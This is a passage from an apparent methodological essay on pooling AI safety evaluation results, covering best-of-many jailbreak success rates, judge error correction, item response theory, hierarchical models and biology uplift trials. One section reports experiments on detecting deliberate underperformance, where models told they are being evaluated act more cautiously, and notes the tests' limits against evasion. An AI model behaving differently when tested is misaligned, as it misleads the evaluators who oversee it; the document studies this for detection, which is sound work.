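With p at 1% and K at 392, the chance of at least one success is 98%. The 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers generated 392 outputs per goal for the first method and scored the most promising one, but generated only one output per goal for the second. On the log odds scale, 1% and 98% are 8.5 apart, while the typical τ for a log odds ratio in medicine is about 0.3.

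An analyst cannot calculate the share of goals on which a model fails at least once in 49 attempts from its average single-attempt failure rate alone. Suppose that average is 20%. If the model always fails on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest, the share after 49 attempts is still 20%. If it has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt at every goal, the share is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied how randomly two Llama 2 models chose their words. The failure rate for single outputs stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of goals with at least one failure in 49 outputs rose with randomness, because more goals had a small chance of failure instead of almost none.

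They also sent the smaller model the 160 requests without a jailbreak. The original study had reported a rate of 31% from one output per request. With 50 outputs per request and very random sampling, the rate was 83%, close to the 88% the study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The judges were not identical, but most of a jailbreak's apparent effect can evidently come from counting the best of many attempts.

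The term "attack success rate" still refers to two different quantities. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for AI agents, defines it as successful attacks divided by all attempts. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, defines it as the share of cases with at least one failure in n runs. Capability scores have the same ambiguity. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found that counting success in any of four attempts raised scores on one benchmark by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points over a single attempt. In the simulated network attack described earlier, a lab that counted any success in ten attempts would have given Kimi K3, which succeeded once, the same score as the models that succeeded six and seven times.

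Published counts for each goal would solve part of the problem. If a system fails in k of four runs on a given goal, *V³AST-Bench* estimates the chance of at least one failure in n runs as

1 − C(4 − k, n) / C(4, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. Averaging this over goals gives the rate for one, two, three or four attempts. Going beyond four requires assumptions. A goal with a 5% chance of failure per attempt shows no failure in four runs 81% of the time, yet the system would almost certainly fail on it within 392. The attempts may not be independent either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-duplicate attempts and attempts that adapt to earlier answers produce different curves, and it treats single-attempt and multi-attempt rates as separate estimands.

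### How judge errors change a rate

Suppose two labs agree on the goals and the number of attempts. Their results still depend on the judge. A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe outputs that it wrongly flags. If r is the true failure rate, the flagged outputs consist of real failures, with probability TPR × r, and false alarms, with probability FPR × (1 − r). The expected measured rate is therefore

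TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time. The judge labels about 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The error rates in the table follow from those figures, and the last column applies them to systems that fail 1% of the time.

| System | TPR | FPR | Accuracy when r = 50% | Measured rate when r = 50% | Measured rate when r = 1% |
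|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 46% | 17% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 60% | 31% |

With 400 outputs from each system, the 14-point gap would be four times its standard error, and testing more outputs would only make the false conclusion look more certain. When the true rate is 1%, nearly everything the judge flags is a false alarm.

Real judges can disagree much more than this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three models and scored the outputs in three ways. One method's success rate was 96.0% by a rule that looks for refusal phrases, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by a language model with detailed scoring instructions. When they reviewed 50 of these outputs, they found that 31 only restated the request in English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help an attacker. For another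 method, the classifier was stricter than the language model, giving a rate of zero where the language model gave 37.3%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels for 6,642 outputs from four models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were right slightly more than half the time. Their accuracy also depended on which model produced the output. For plain requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of outputs from a Llama model and 58% from a Gemma model. But people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which leaves out most ordinary refusals. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to the hard cases, and accuracy over a whole test would be higher.

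In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a language-model judge agreed closely with a human on whether 185 outputs were unsafe (Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The judge was about equally reliable in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Judges are probably a smaller problem for tests like the simulated network attack, where a program can check whether the attacker reached the target.

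Judges may also disagree because they apply different definitions of failure. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same outputs to judge. The judges agreed fairly well about violence and similar harms but much less about advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge marked most such advice as unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give it, while others accepted it. Measuring error rates can't settle this disagreement, because TPR and FPR are undefined until people agree on what counts as a failure.

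### Correcting for the judge

Once there is an agreed definition, and the judge's error rates are known, solving the equation above for r gives

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model judges. For both system A and system B, it gives 0.30/0.60, which is the correct 50%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the basic requirement that TPR exceed FPR, meaning the judge is better than guessing. If the two are equal, the measured rate is the same whatever the true rate.

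People have to estimate both error rates by labelling a sample of outputs themselves, and even with a good judge and a respectable number of labels, low failure rates remain very uncertain. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) labelled 200 outputs, 112 of them unsafe and 88 safe. Its judge missed 13 of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged one safe output, so its TPR was about 88% and its FPR about 1%. Correcting for these errors turns a measured failure rate of 30% into 33%, and one of 3% into 2.1%. But one false alarm in 88 is compatible with an FPR of up to about 6%, in which case every apparent failure in the 3% could be a false alarm.

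Lee and colleagues show how to include this uncertainty. In terms of failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − r)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + r² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

where q is the measured rate, n is the number of tested outputs, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe outputs that people labelled. For system A with 400 tested outputs and 100 labels of each kind, the standard error rises from 2.5 percentage points before correction to 6.3 after it. Testing more outputs cannot bring it below 4.7, because the last two terms depend only on the human labels. An analyst who enters the corrected rate in a meta-analysis should use the larger standard error as s.

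The correction also requires the judge's error rates to apply to the system under test. Lee and colleagues emphasise that it remains valid when failures are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the test, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. That condition fails if one model's outputs are harder for the judge to assess. Applying system A's error rates to system B gives a corrected rate of 73%, so the correction widens a false gap from 14 points to 23.

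Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real models and biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but in one judge's raw scores it was 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, it was 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). On Gemma 3's answers, the judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by only 0.09. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler advises checking how good the judge is for each model and making weaker claims when the judge is poor.

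If its results are to be pooled, a lab should therefore have people label some outputs from every model it tests. Labs that use the same judge and the same labelled sample share the errors of both. Their results may agree closely and suggest a small between-lab spread (τ) even though the average is wrong, as happened with the published small trials of magnesium.

### Is there one quantity called safety?

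Labs also use different benchmarks, and a rate of 10% on easy questions can indicate a weaker model than 10% on hard ones. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for comparing people who sat different exams, offers a way to put such results on one scale. The version in Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gives the log odds that a model passes an item as

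a × (ability − b).

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination a is how sharply that chance rises around b. A model one unit above an item's difficulty passes 73% of the time if a is 1 and 95% of the time if a is 3. If enough models have answered both easy and hard items, the analyst can estimate every item's difficulty and then compare models that answered different items. The method uses partial pooling, because a prior on ability pulls the estimate for a model with few answers towards the average.

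Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks totaling 5,255 items. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for underlying factors that would explain the differences between the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm".

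Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones that only look harmful. The correlation was between −0.67 and −0.77, depending on the benchmark. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Five of the eight benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get full marks on those five and none on the benchmark of harmless requests. Averaging scores across the suite would therefore favor indiscriminate refusal.

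Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat their factor names as summaries of a pattern. The contextual-harm factor calls for further caution because it may partly reflect the scoring method. They scored each benchmark with the judge its creators prescribed, and the two benchmarks behind this factor are the only two scored by matching phrases in the text.

The same statistical model can help detect deliberate underperformance, in which an AI model behaves differently when tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by telling AI models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which makes them look safer than they are. An AI model that does this on only some items will pass hard items and fail easy ones, which is improbable at any single level of ability. At a threshold that also flagged 10% of the ordinary models, a test for this pattern caught at least 90% of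 these selective cases. It caught only 35% of the cases in which a model was cautious on every item, because such a model looks just like one that is cautious even when it isn't being tested. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these cases, but this requires a trustworthy earlier result.

All of these models were following an instruction, so the experiments do not show whether the tests would catch a model trained to evade them. Because of false alarms, if one model in a hundred underperformed selectively, only about one in twelve flagged models would be a real case. A flag also does not show how the model would have behaved otherwise, so it is a reason to exclude a result from a meta-analysis but does not provide a way to correct it.

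Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined whether even one benchmark measures a single quantity. They used results for 81 models from Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark suite. Four of its datasets test whether models refuse harmful requests, and on three of them the models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average. Almost every model is near the ceiling on such tests, so the results would show little heterogeneity even if the models would differ on harder requests.

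The remaining benchmark was HarmBench, a set of about 400 harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. Their best statistical model with a single ability had a log-loss, a measure of prediction error, of 0.322. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text had a log-loss of 0.258. They suggest that copyright requests differ from the others because an AI model's answer to them depends mostly on which texts it memorised. When the copyright requests were excluded, separating the other two kinds reduced the error only slightly, from 0.293 to 0.278.

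Stewart and colleagues also asked whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the same overall ability passed the same items. The two groups differed on 13 of 398 items. When models were matched on ability within each kind of request, only one item still differed. This suggests that the overall score combined different strengths, but it doesn't rule out real differences between the developers, because the narrower abilities were estimated from the same items being tested. The groups had only 21 and 11 models, and models from one company resemble each other. Two language models served as judges, and their errors could also have contributed to the pattern.

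### What heterogeneity can represent

The parameter τ suits differences whose direction nobody could have predicted before seeing the results, such as those caused by minor choices in running a benchmark. *SafetyRepro* (2026) varied the wording around each question, the randomness of the output and the number of worked examples shown to the model. On three of four benchmarks, these choices explained more of the variance in scores than the choice of model did. The ratios were 2.4, 3.8 and 14.9, though the last is very uncertain (interval 3.2 to 249). If labs make such choices more or less arbitrarily, a random-effects model can treat their results as exchangeable, but τ would then be large and earlier results would have little weight.

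Other differences have a known direction. Allowing more attempts raises the failure rate, and so does using a judge with more false alarms, so an analyst who knows the protocols can predict which lab will report the higher figure. Leaving these differences to τ would ignore that knowledge. It is better to convert the results to the same number of attempts, correct them for the judge and adjust for item difficulty, if the labs have published counts for each goal, human labels for each model and results for each item. An analyst who lacks these data could instead add a bias term with a prior that is not centred on zero.

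No correction makes results comparable when their estimands differ, as when labs disagree about what counts as a failure or when one tests refusals of harmful requests and another tests answers to harmless ones. Pooling a single-attempt rate of 1% with a best-of-392 rate of 98% on the log odds scale, with equal weights, gives an average of 42%, which is not the failure rate of any system under any rule. With many such results, the estimate of τ would be so large that earlier results would hardly affect the estimate for a new one. With two or three, a prior for τ taken from medicine could hide the problem and pull a new result towards that average. The analyst therefore has to sort results by estimand before fitting the model.

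## How are hierarchical models already used in AI evaluation?

When an evaluator tests several AI models with one protocol, the items, the judge and the counting rule stay the same. The results therefore usually share an estimand and avoid many of the mismatches that arise between labs. Researchers already fit partial-pooling models to such data, and some of their estimates show how large τ can be.

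### Attempts, items, domains and models

Evaluation data are nested. A model makes repeated attempts at an item, such as a question or a task, and each item belongs to a domain, such as coding. Models are crossed with items, because every model usually attempts the same ones. A logistic model with partial pooling reflects this structure:

x ~ Binomial(n, p)

logit(p) = β + M + D + I + MD + MI

Here x is the number of successes in n attempts by one model at one item, and logit(p) is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The constant β is the average log odds. Each of the other terms is an adjustment drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation.

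| Term | Varies by | A large standard deviation means that |
|---|---|---|
| M | model | some models are better than others overall |
| D | domain | some domains are harder than others |
| I | item within a domain | a domain mixes easy and hard items |
| MD | model and domain | models have different strong and weak domains |
| MI | model and item | models of equal ability solve different items |

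A simple meta-analysis has one τ, but this hierarchical model has five. Shrinkage happens at every level, so if an AI model has made few attempts in a domain, its estimate there moves towards what its other results, and other models' results in that domain, would predict. D and I matter when estimating an absolute failure rate, but they cancel when comparing two models that attempt the same items, because they affect both equally.

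### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models, with three example analyses.

In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Counting every answer equally gives an overall rate of about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model puts the overall rate midway between the two domains' rates. Luettgau and colleagues regard the simple average as an overestimate, but the two figures estimate different quantities, since the simple average is taken over questions and the hierarchical one over domains.

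They also say that ordinary standard errors are misleadingly narrow beside the hierarchical model's intervals, but a bar of one standard error on each side is only about a 68% interval. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding questions runs from 44% to 50%, almost the same as the hierarchical one. With this much data, partial pooling hardly changes the estimate for either domain.

The second analysis compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and finds differences on the same two as ordinary t-tests do. The third covers 11,650 attempts by four models, using different amounts of reasoning effort, at GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary around its predicted value, fitted this pattern better than a binomial model. More reasoning effort helped OpenAI's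 o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and helped o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

### Fewer than 20 data points

Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional methods need at least 20 to 30 data points per group, but that partial pooling gives stable estimates with fewer. This matters because one attempt at an agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. The UK AI Security Institute presents reliable evaluation with smaller datasets as a practical benefit in its summary of *HiBayES*.

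None of the three analyses tests this. The smallest benchmark in the first two had 257 questions. The third had only ten attempts per task but thousands in total, and its estimates couldn't be checked because nobody knew the true success rates.

When groups are small, the results depend heavily on the prior for the standard deviations. Luettgau and colleagues often use a half-normal prior with scale 0.1 on the log odds scale, which they call mildly informative. It puts 95% probability on standard deviations below 0.2. With a standard deviation of 0.2, nearly all domains would have odds of success within a factor of 1.5 of the average. In their first analysis, which had enough data to overcome the prior, the odds for reasoning were almost six times those for coding.

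Suppose instead that the model had answered 20 questions in each domain, getting 17 right in reasoning and 9 in coding. In a rough calculation with the same priors, the gap of 40 percentage points shrinks to about 2. With a scale of 1 instead of 0.1, it shrinks to between 25 and 30 points. Both sets of estimates would change little if the test were repeated, but the first set is stable mainly because the data barely affect it. The prior for the overall rate causes a similar problem when failures are rare, because it is centred on 50% and a rate of 1% lies about four standard deviations away.

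Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two models as equivalent if one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is risky in small samples. A model that succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts has an interval from about 23% to 77%, which contains the interval of a model that succeeds in 700 of 1,000. Under the rule, success rates of 50% and 70% would count as equivalent because the first is poorly measured.

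Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for pooling small groups in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They estimated four language models' accuracy on each topic from small samples of large benchmarks, treated accuracy on the full benchmark as the true value, and repeated this 1,000 times. Their estimator is the shrinkage formula for a single study, with μ replaced by an accuracy that a regression predicts from the other topics and models.

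On multiple-choice benchmarks, the mean squared error was on average 30% lower than with separate estimates, and the regression helped most on topics with 15 questions or fewer. The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower, but their actual coverage was sometimes closer to 90%. In one test on generated text, where most groups were large, shrinkage slightly increased the error.

These benchmarks had at least 40 topics each, so the method could learn τ from the data. Even if every group's true rate were known, an estimate of τ from k groups would have a relative error of roughly 1/√(2(k − 1)), which is 11% for 40 groups and 71% for two. Partial pooling can therefore work well with ten observations per group if there are many groups. With only two or three groups, most of the information about τ has to come from the analyst's prior, as in a meta-analysis of two trials.

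A simulation in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) shows how easily the effect of a prior can be mistaken for a benefit of pooling. Models A and B both have a true accuracy of 50% on two large tasks. On a third task, with only 200 questions, A's true accuracy is 50% and B's is 52.5%. A bootstrap analysis, which resamples the questions, does not show which model is better on average, but a hierarchical model correctly favours B. However, its prior for B was centred on the true answer, 52.5%, and carried as much weight as 4,000 questions. By a rough calculation, B's estimated advantage across the three tasks is 1.3 percentage points, and it would have been 1.2 without any data from the third task.

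Analysts can expose this dependence by using a set of priors instead of a single one. If the conclusion changes from one prior to another, the data did not settle it. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines this idea with partial pooling across the subdomains of a domain.

### A randomised trial of AI assistance

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift trial, the kind of evaluation closest to a clinical trial. The investigators randomised 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. The 76 people in the control arm had internet access without language models, and the other 77 had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over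 eight weeks. The investigators registered the trial in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which arm.

The primary outcome was completing three core tasks out of five. Four people with AI access achieved this (5.2%), compared with five in the control arm (6.6%). The risk ratio, which divides the first rate by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant benefit from AI access, but the interval is wide enough that a large benefit remains possible.

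Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% in the control arm and 40.4% in the AI arm. In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. A prior based on those forecasts would have centred on a risk ratio of 2.25. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Hong and colleagues then fitted a hierarchical logistic model to all five tasks, partially pooling the effect of AI access across tasks and allowing for differences in skill between participants. For the three core tasks together, the estimated risk ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). On the log scale, that interval is about half as wide as the original one, a reduction that would normally require nearly four times as many participants. Most of the extra information came from tasks that more people completed, so the narrower interval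 is justified only if the effects of AI on different tasks are exchangeable.

The model also predicts the risk ratio for new participants on a new task of the same general kind, which corresponds to θ_new, the effect in a new study. The estimate was 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. Hong and colleagues conclude that an average effect larger than 2.62 is unlikely. That limit applies to a single task. If AI raised the success rate 1.4-fold on each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three would rise 2.7-fold.

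There are two reasons to be cautious about this analysis. Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, although three alternative models gave similar pooled estimates. Five tasks are too few to show clearly how much the effect varies between tasks, so the width of the predicted range depends partly on the prior for that variation.

### Which uplift trials could supply a prior?

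Earlier trials could in principle have narrowed this interval. According to Hong and colleagues, most public studies from 2023 and 2024 asked people to find information or write plans, so their outcomes differ from laboratory success. The few hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants, a short duration, or both. With five people per arm and a success rate of about one half, the standard error of a log risk ratio is about 0.63. Such a trial is compatible with any risk ratio from a third to three times its estimate, so a prior based on it would be relevant but would contain little information.

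Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report a much more precise result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based questions and problems. The two studies appeared in the same month, and either could serve as a prior for the other.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 57, of whom 47 had a background in science or engineering |
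| Assignment | Each person randomised to one arm | 10 people alternated between arms; 47 stayed in one |
| Outcome | Success at physical laboratory tasks | Accuracy of answers |
| Time allowed | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| AI models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Several models, many of them the same |
| Estimated effect | 1.42 times the success rate (0.74 to 2.62) | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63 to 6.87) |

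The two estimates are 2.7 standard errors apart on the log scale. They come from overlapping sets of AI models, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain most of this gap. The difference in outcomes measured is a more plausible explanation, since knowing the answer to a question is only part of carrying out a procedure by hand.

If an analyst had overlooked this difference and used the computer-based result as a prior for the laboratory trial, a rough calculation with τ at zero would put the estimated effect in the laboratory at 2.8, with an interval from 1.9 to 4.1. With τ at 0.5, the estimate would be about 1.65. Even a large τ does not represent the difference in outcomes well, because most people would have expected AI to help more with answering questions than with manual work.

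The laboratory trial is a better source for a prior on a future laboratory trial. The formula for borrowing from a single study adds 2τ² to that study's variance. With τ at 0.19, the typical value for log risk ratios in medicine, the prediction for a new trial ranges from about 0.6 to 3.2. This assumes that uplift trials vary no more than medical ones, which is doubtful because new AI models appear every few months. Participants gained access to two new models during the eight-week laboratory trial.

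### How much do agent scores vary?

Tests without human participants provide enough data to estimate several versions of τ. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public platform run by researchers at Princeton. The data cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. Their logistic model resembles the one above, but has benchmarks in place of domains and extra terms for scaffolds.

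| Source of variation | Standard deviation in log odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 | 1.39 to 4.21 |
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 |
| Task and scaffold | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Task and model | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 |
| Model | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Benchmark and scaffold | 0.69 | 0.06 to 1.43 |
| Benchmark, model and scaffold | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.79 |
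| Benchmark and model | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.80 |
| Model and scaffold | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 |

τ depends on what differs between the results an analyst wants to pool. If two results come from different models on the same task with the same scaffold, every term that involves the model contributes. Adding the squares of those five terms' standard deviations and taking the square root gives a τ of about 1.4. For one model with different scaffolds, τ is about 1.6.

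A slight improvement in a model barely changes its results on tasks that nearly every model solves or fails, so a benchmark's average moves less than the log odds of success on a task of middling difficulty. A standard approximation accounts for this by dividing τ by √(1 + 0.35v), where v is the variance between tasks for a given system. Here v is about 7.6, so the divisor is about 1.9.

| What differs between the results | τ for one task | τ for a score over many tasks |
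|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Scaffold | 1.6 | 0.65 |
| Both | 2.1 | 0.8 |

These figures are rough, but even the smallest is about twice the typical τ for log odds ratios in medicine. Results on other models therefore add little to a test of a new one. With τ at 1.4, even an unlimited number of such results would add only as much information as about two extra attempts at the task if the success rate is near 50%, or about five if it is near 10%. For a score over many tasks, with τ at 0.6 and a success rate near 50%, they would add as much as about 11 extra tasks.

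The estimates for scaffolds are much less certain than those for models. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark, so it is difficult to separate a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. The success rates measure capability. Refusal rates for harmful requests may vary more or less than success rates, because developers can change how often a model refuses without changing what it is able to do.

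Hardy and colleagues used a prior with a scale of 2.5 for each standard deviation, 25 times the scale in many of the HiBayES examples. The narrower prior gives a probability of about two in ten million that models differ by at least 0.52, the lower end of Hardy and colleagues' interval. An evaluator who applied that prior to a few agent results would conclude that the models were equally capable, almost regardless of the data.

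The same variances show that repeated attempts at a task can add little information about similar tasks. In a rough calculation for a system that solves half its tasks, two attempts at the same task have a correlation of at least 0.5. UK AISI's 350 attempts, five at each of 70 tasks, would then provide no more information about similar tasks than roughly 117 independent attempts. The repeated attempts provide more information if only those 70 tasks matter.

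Adding tasks also improves the reliability of a ranking only so far. Hardy and colleagues define reliability as the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. It was between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the benchmark, for combinations of a model and a scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves, because a model that does well with one scaffold may do badly with another. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. A meta-analysis of a few trials is limited in the same way, however many patients they enrol. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

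### Deciding when to stop

Hierarchical models can also guide how much data to collect. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing an item, or a whole group of items, once the credible interval for its success rate is narrow enough. In nine trial runs of about 2,000 attempts each, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts. Stopping early changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

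Stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, since a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts may look incapable after 50. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the software therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. None of the nine runs had a rate that low, but Pilditch tested this safeguard separately. Under such rules, some items get many more attempts than others, so anyone pooling the results later needs the counts for each item.

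### One evaluator's data and many labs' data

Each of these analyses pools data within one study or platform. Hardy and colleagues include models from many developers, but all the attempts in their main analysis come from one leaderboard. None pools safety results that different labs produced with their own protocols.

Pooling across labs would require at least two more terms in the logistic model. One would represent a lab's tendency to report high or low rates for every model, for instance because of its judge or its token limit. The other would allow this tendency to differ between models. When all the data come from one evaluator, the first term is the same for every result and is absorbed into β, and the second can't be distinguished from real differences between models. One evaluator's data can't show how much labs differ, however many attempts it makes. The values of τ in the table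 above therefore exclude any differences between labs that are not due to the model or the scaffold.

If each lab tested only its own models, even data from many labs could not show whether a low failure rate came from a safer model or a more lenient test. Hardy and colleagues note that a prior can still produce estimates in such cases but cannot supply the missing evidence. They could separate the effects of models from those of benchmarks partly because nine models appeared on every benchmark and one scaffold appeared on eight of the nine benchmarks. A pooled analysis of several labs' results would similarly need some models that more than one lab had tested.

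In their one comparison with other evaluators' results, Hardy and colleagues checked whether their pooled estimates ranked models in the same order as four outside benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the leaderboard's scores. Only 6 to 20 models overlapped with each benchmark, and the difference was uncertain for each one. An analysis of all 52 outside results, with terms for the benchmark and the organisation that reported them, gave 0.63 and 0.43. This suggests that pooled estimates of capability can carry over to other evaluators' tests. But a ranking stays the same if one evaluator's rates are all twice as high as another's, so the comparison does not show whether the rates would agree.

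Luettgau and colleagues propose that evaluators store their posterior distributions and use them as priors for later tests, either privately or by sharing them. Within one lab, the old and new tests would at least have similar testing practices. A lab that used another lab's posterior unchanged would be assuming that the two labs' tests do not differ. To allow for differences, it would need to widen the distribution, but it could not estimate by how much from one evaluator's data.

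## Can results on earlier AI models serve as a prior for a new one?

A lab that runs the same test on every model it builds has a failure rate for each one. When it builds a new model, it has to decide how much weight to give the earlier rates.

Suppose that the earlier models averaged −3.0 in log odds of failure, a rate of 4.7%, and that the new model fails 12 of 100 tests. Its log odds are ln(12/88), or −1.99, with a standard error of 0.31. Suppose also that the lab will not release a model whose estimated failure rate is above 10%. Taking μ as exactly −3.0, the shrinkage formula gives these results:

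| Assumed τ | Weight on earlier models | Estimated failure rate (95% interval) | Probability that the rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 6.3% (4.6% to 8.5%) | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 9.4% (5.8% to 14.7%) | 39% |
| 1.0 | 9% | 11.1% (6.6% to 18.2%) | 66% |
| No borrowing | 0% | 12.0% (6.9% to 20.0%) | 75% |

The model passes if τ is 0.2 or 0.5 and fails if τ is 1. The estimate crosses 10% when τ is about 0.61. The new result is some evidence against a τ of 0.2, because a gap this large between the new model and the average would occur less than 1% of the time if τ were that small. But the result barely helps distinguish 0.5 from 1, so whether the lab releases this model depends on how much it assumes models differ.

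A stricter lab might require at most a 5% probability that the true rate exceeds 10%. The model would then fail for any τ above about 0.28.

### Would anyone have predicted the order?

Here too, whether the models are exchangeable depends on what the lab would predict without seeing the failure rates. For dangerous capabilities, a model's release date alone helps predict the result. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%, a rise of 2.2 in log odds. Anyone who knew the release dates could have predicted the direction of that change. An average over old models would therefore underestimate a new model's capability.

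Safeguards change quickly too. AISI found that experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. But newer models do not always refuse harmful requests more reliably. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted 620 confirmed harmful outputs from Claude Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, although the later version was tested against only half as many families of attack. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), Mitra gave four generations of Google's Gemma models the same 400 harmful requests and recorded harmful answers to 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6% of them.

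That last sequence would have been hard to predict from release order alone. Exchangeability is therefore a more reasonable assumption for refusal failures than for capabilities, provided τ is large enough to allow for such swings.

### How much do failure rates vary between models?

The most direct test of using an earlier model's results to predict a new model's behaviour is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It compared ways of forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in real ChatGPT conversations. One forecast was the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2. Nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and for most of those the old rate was the better forecast. The other 11 changed more, including extremist content, which became about five times as common.

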